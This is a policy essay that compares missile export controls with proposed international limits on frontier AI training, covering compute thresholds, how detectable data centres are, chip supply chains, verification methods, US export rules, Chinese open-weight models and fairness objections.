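A thief can copy a model's weights immediately and needs only suitable chips to run them. Rocket makers have to build each rocket and usually need flight tests, which other countries can often detect.

Export officials also have trouble detecting when models leave a country. SIPRI notes that AI models almost always cross borders as data, so enforcement depends on specialised audits and digital forensics. Some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

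Training is easier to hide than a flight test, though this depends on the scale of the training. *How to Catch a GPU* describes what data centres of different sizes look like from outside. The table adds how much training each could do in about four months at the chip speed given in the MIRI draft.

| H100 chips, or equivalent | Power | Appearance | Operations in about four months |
|---|---|---|---|
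| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building | 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Large site that is hard to hide | 10²⁷ |

Satellites can find most data centres with 10,000 chips or more if nobody has tried to hide them. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one in the sample.

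Where governments draw the line affects how they can enforce it. Satellites would probably reveal a site that could perform 10²⁷ operations in a few months, the limit suggested in Keep the Future Human. A site that could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in the same time would fit in a shipping container. The draft would therefore allow no more than 16 H100s together outside monitored facilities, since 16 chips would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. According to the draft, clusters this small would be challenging to find.

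*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that power use can reveal a large cluster but not, by itself, whether the cluster is training AI or running climate simulations or financial models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a developer could split one large training run among several small data centres. It says inspectors probably could not safely ignore sites with hundreds or even a few thousand chips.

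### What are AI's missile factories?

The MTCR's only absolute prohibition covers production facilities, because a country that buys a missile factory can become a new supplier. The nearest AI counterpart to the factory is a large data centre, where developers make models. Advanced chips correspond to the factory's equipment, and a country that wants to make its own chips needs another set of machines.

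AI's supply chain is easier to control than the missile trade was. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. With so few suppliers, governments could track every new AI chip or, as a last resort, halt production. The MIRI draft also says monitoring is feasible, but notes that China is developing its own supply chain.

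The draft proposes these rules for exports:

| Item | Sale to a member | Sale to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Machines for making AI chips | Only if the Executive Council agrees unanimously | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and the machines for making them | No restriction | Only with authorisation and tracking |

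The MIRI draft treats chipmaking machines more strictly than chips because AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a chip factory could keep supplying a country long after it left the agreement. The MTCR's factory ban rests on similar reasoning but makes no exception for members. The draft would also let the council cap total chip production so that no country could stockpile a large number of chips and then withdraw.

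Existing chips are a harder problem than new ones. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but found the data centres for only about 15 per cent. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. One per cent of those, if gathered in one place and as fast as H100s, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months.

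Inspectors must also check what the known data centres are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to do this: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure power and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people need relatively little preparation, but the technical ones need much more research before they could withstand a state determined to cheat.

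*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that a verifier record a digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the record. This could expose undeclared work at a known site, but it would not help inspectors find a secret one.

### Civil demand

Category I was hard to maintain even for satellite launchers, which few countries wanted to build. AI has far more users. SIPRI describes it as ubiquitous in business, science and everyday life, and new general-purpose models can be useful in all three. In this respect, AI is more like crewed aircraft, whose trade the MTCR's founders thought too large to control.

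Supporters of a reserved category can reply that a limit on new training would leave existing services running. The MIRI draft would let companies keep using current models and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Data centres could stay in private hands, under monitoring. People would therefore lose less at first, but the loss would grow each year as they went without the better general models that developers might otherwise have built.

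Lost drone sales helped persuade the United States to loosen its reading of Category I, although the market for large drones was small. Companies that had invested heavily in frontier AI would have much more to gain from exceptions, so a near-prohibition on frontier AI would face greater commercial pressure than Category I did.

### Exceptions and intent

Each MTCR partner decides for itself when to make a rare exception. If members of a frontier AI agreement had the same discretion, a government could license its leading company to train above the threshold and call the case exceptional. Other governments would see little difference between that and leaving the agreement. The members would therefore have to approve exceptions together, as the MIRI draft proposes for chip-making machines.

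An intent test would carry over better to chips than to models. Officials can refuse chips or computing time to a customer who seems likely to use them for weapons. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 already depends on who the customer is, although the test is where a company has its headquarters rather than what it plans to do. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, and counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work between them.

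Identifying the real customer can still be hard. In *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, McQue (2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed International, a data-centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights without knowing who will download them or why, so there is no customer to assess. An intent test could stop a sale to a particular group, but a government worried about dangerous uses of an open-weight model would have to prevent its publication altogether.

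### Amendments and reinterpretation

If governments could change a reserved category's rules only by consensus, as in the MTCR, any one of them could block a lower compute threshold when better methods made it necessary.

The MIRI draft tries to avoid this by giving authority to a small Executive Council, at first only the United States and China. A technical body could update some rules itself, for example by lowering the limit on chips outside monitored facilities from 16 to 8. Fewer countries would hold a veto than in the MTCR, but the two rivals most likely to disagree would each have one.

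A powerful member could also weaken the default of refusal without a formal amendment, as the United States did for drones. American controls on AI chips show how quickly a government can change such a default. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they do not expect a refusal. A presumption of denial therefore prevents some exports by deterring companies from applying.

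Under the new policy, total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. An independent American laboratory also had to check the chip's performance, so the rule does not rely on the seller's own measurements. A chip that exceeded the limit on either processing power or memory bandwidth still faced a presumption of denial, whereas a missile must reach both the payload and the range limits to fall into Category I. The chip rule is therefore harder to escape by trading one quantity for the other.

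Ten months later the bureau tightened its rules on remote access to chips. Both changes were to national policy, so neither broke an agreement. But a consortium would need a more stable rule, because members would hesitate to close their frontier projects if one government could reopen its own within months.

### Chinese open-weight models

Chinese companies could weaken a reserved category by giving models away, much as North Korea weakened the missile regime from outside by selling missiles. The MIRI draft estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times its proposed limit. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so the problem extends beyond China. Export controls offer little help against such models because they generally exempt software in the public domain, according to SIPRI.

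If China stayed outside a reserved category, its companies could keep publishing models above the threshold, and citizens of member countries could download systems that their own countries had given up developing. The MIRI draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, another developer might catch up in a couple of years. These 2025 estimates are rough, but they explain why the draft starts with both countries.

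If China refused to join, members could try to withhold chips from it. This might slow large training runs, but it would give Chinese companies more reason to develop their own chips, and other countries could help them avoid the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will consider import restrictions and new licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion of its remote-access rule, a form of pressure the MTCR itself lacks.

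China accepts some export controls on its own terms. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) reports that exporters have needed licences since 18 November for certain drones, drone engines and autopilots. The commerce ministry cited national security and non-proliferation obligations. This is weak evidence that Beijing would agree to a reserved category, because the new rules do not stop Chinese companies from developing drones, and officials promised to approve applications that met the requirements.

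If China did join, the concentration of chip production would make it much harder for anyone else to replace Chinese and American developers. The missile regime never had this advantage, because many countries outside it could make missiles. The advantage would shrink as better methods reduced the number of chips a developer needed.

### A club of haves

Other countries could object that the leading AI powers had reached the frontier first and then barred others from it. A former Indian foreign secretary made a similar complaint about missiles, and the MTCR's founders chose not to seek a treaty partly because they feared such complaints.

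The objection applies even to a ban that binds everyone. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese companies would have to stop large new training runs but would keep their existing powerful models. Their governments would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, and either could block another country's purchase of chip-making machines. The draft says this reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". That may explain why the United States and China would accept the arrangement, but it gives other governments little reason to accept it.

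One reply is that an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger every country, so those without frontier companies would also benefit from the ban. This will persuade only governments that believe the danger is serious. Supporters can also point out that a consortium would run frontier AI jointly, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves nuclear weapons in the hands of particular states. How fair the consortium would be depends on who governs it and where it keeps its computers.

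Shared benefits are a more practical answer. Hausenloy and his co-authors would give every member a share of the consortium's discoveries, and the MIRI draft would let members buy AI chips and use them under supervision. The draft compares this to the nuclear system, in which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections in return for access to nuclear materials for peaceful use. Such rewards have some precedent in the missile regime, which Brazil joined after gaining access to American help with its space launchers.

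Benefits may not satisfy a government that wants to develop the technology itself. India, for example, used Russian rocket engines while it continued to develop its own.
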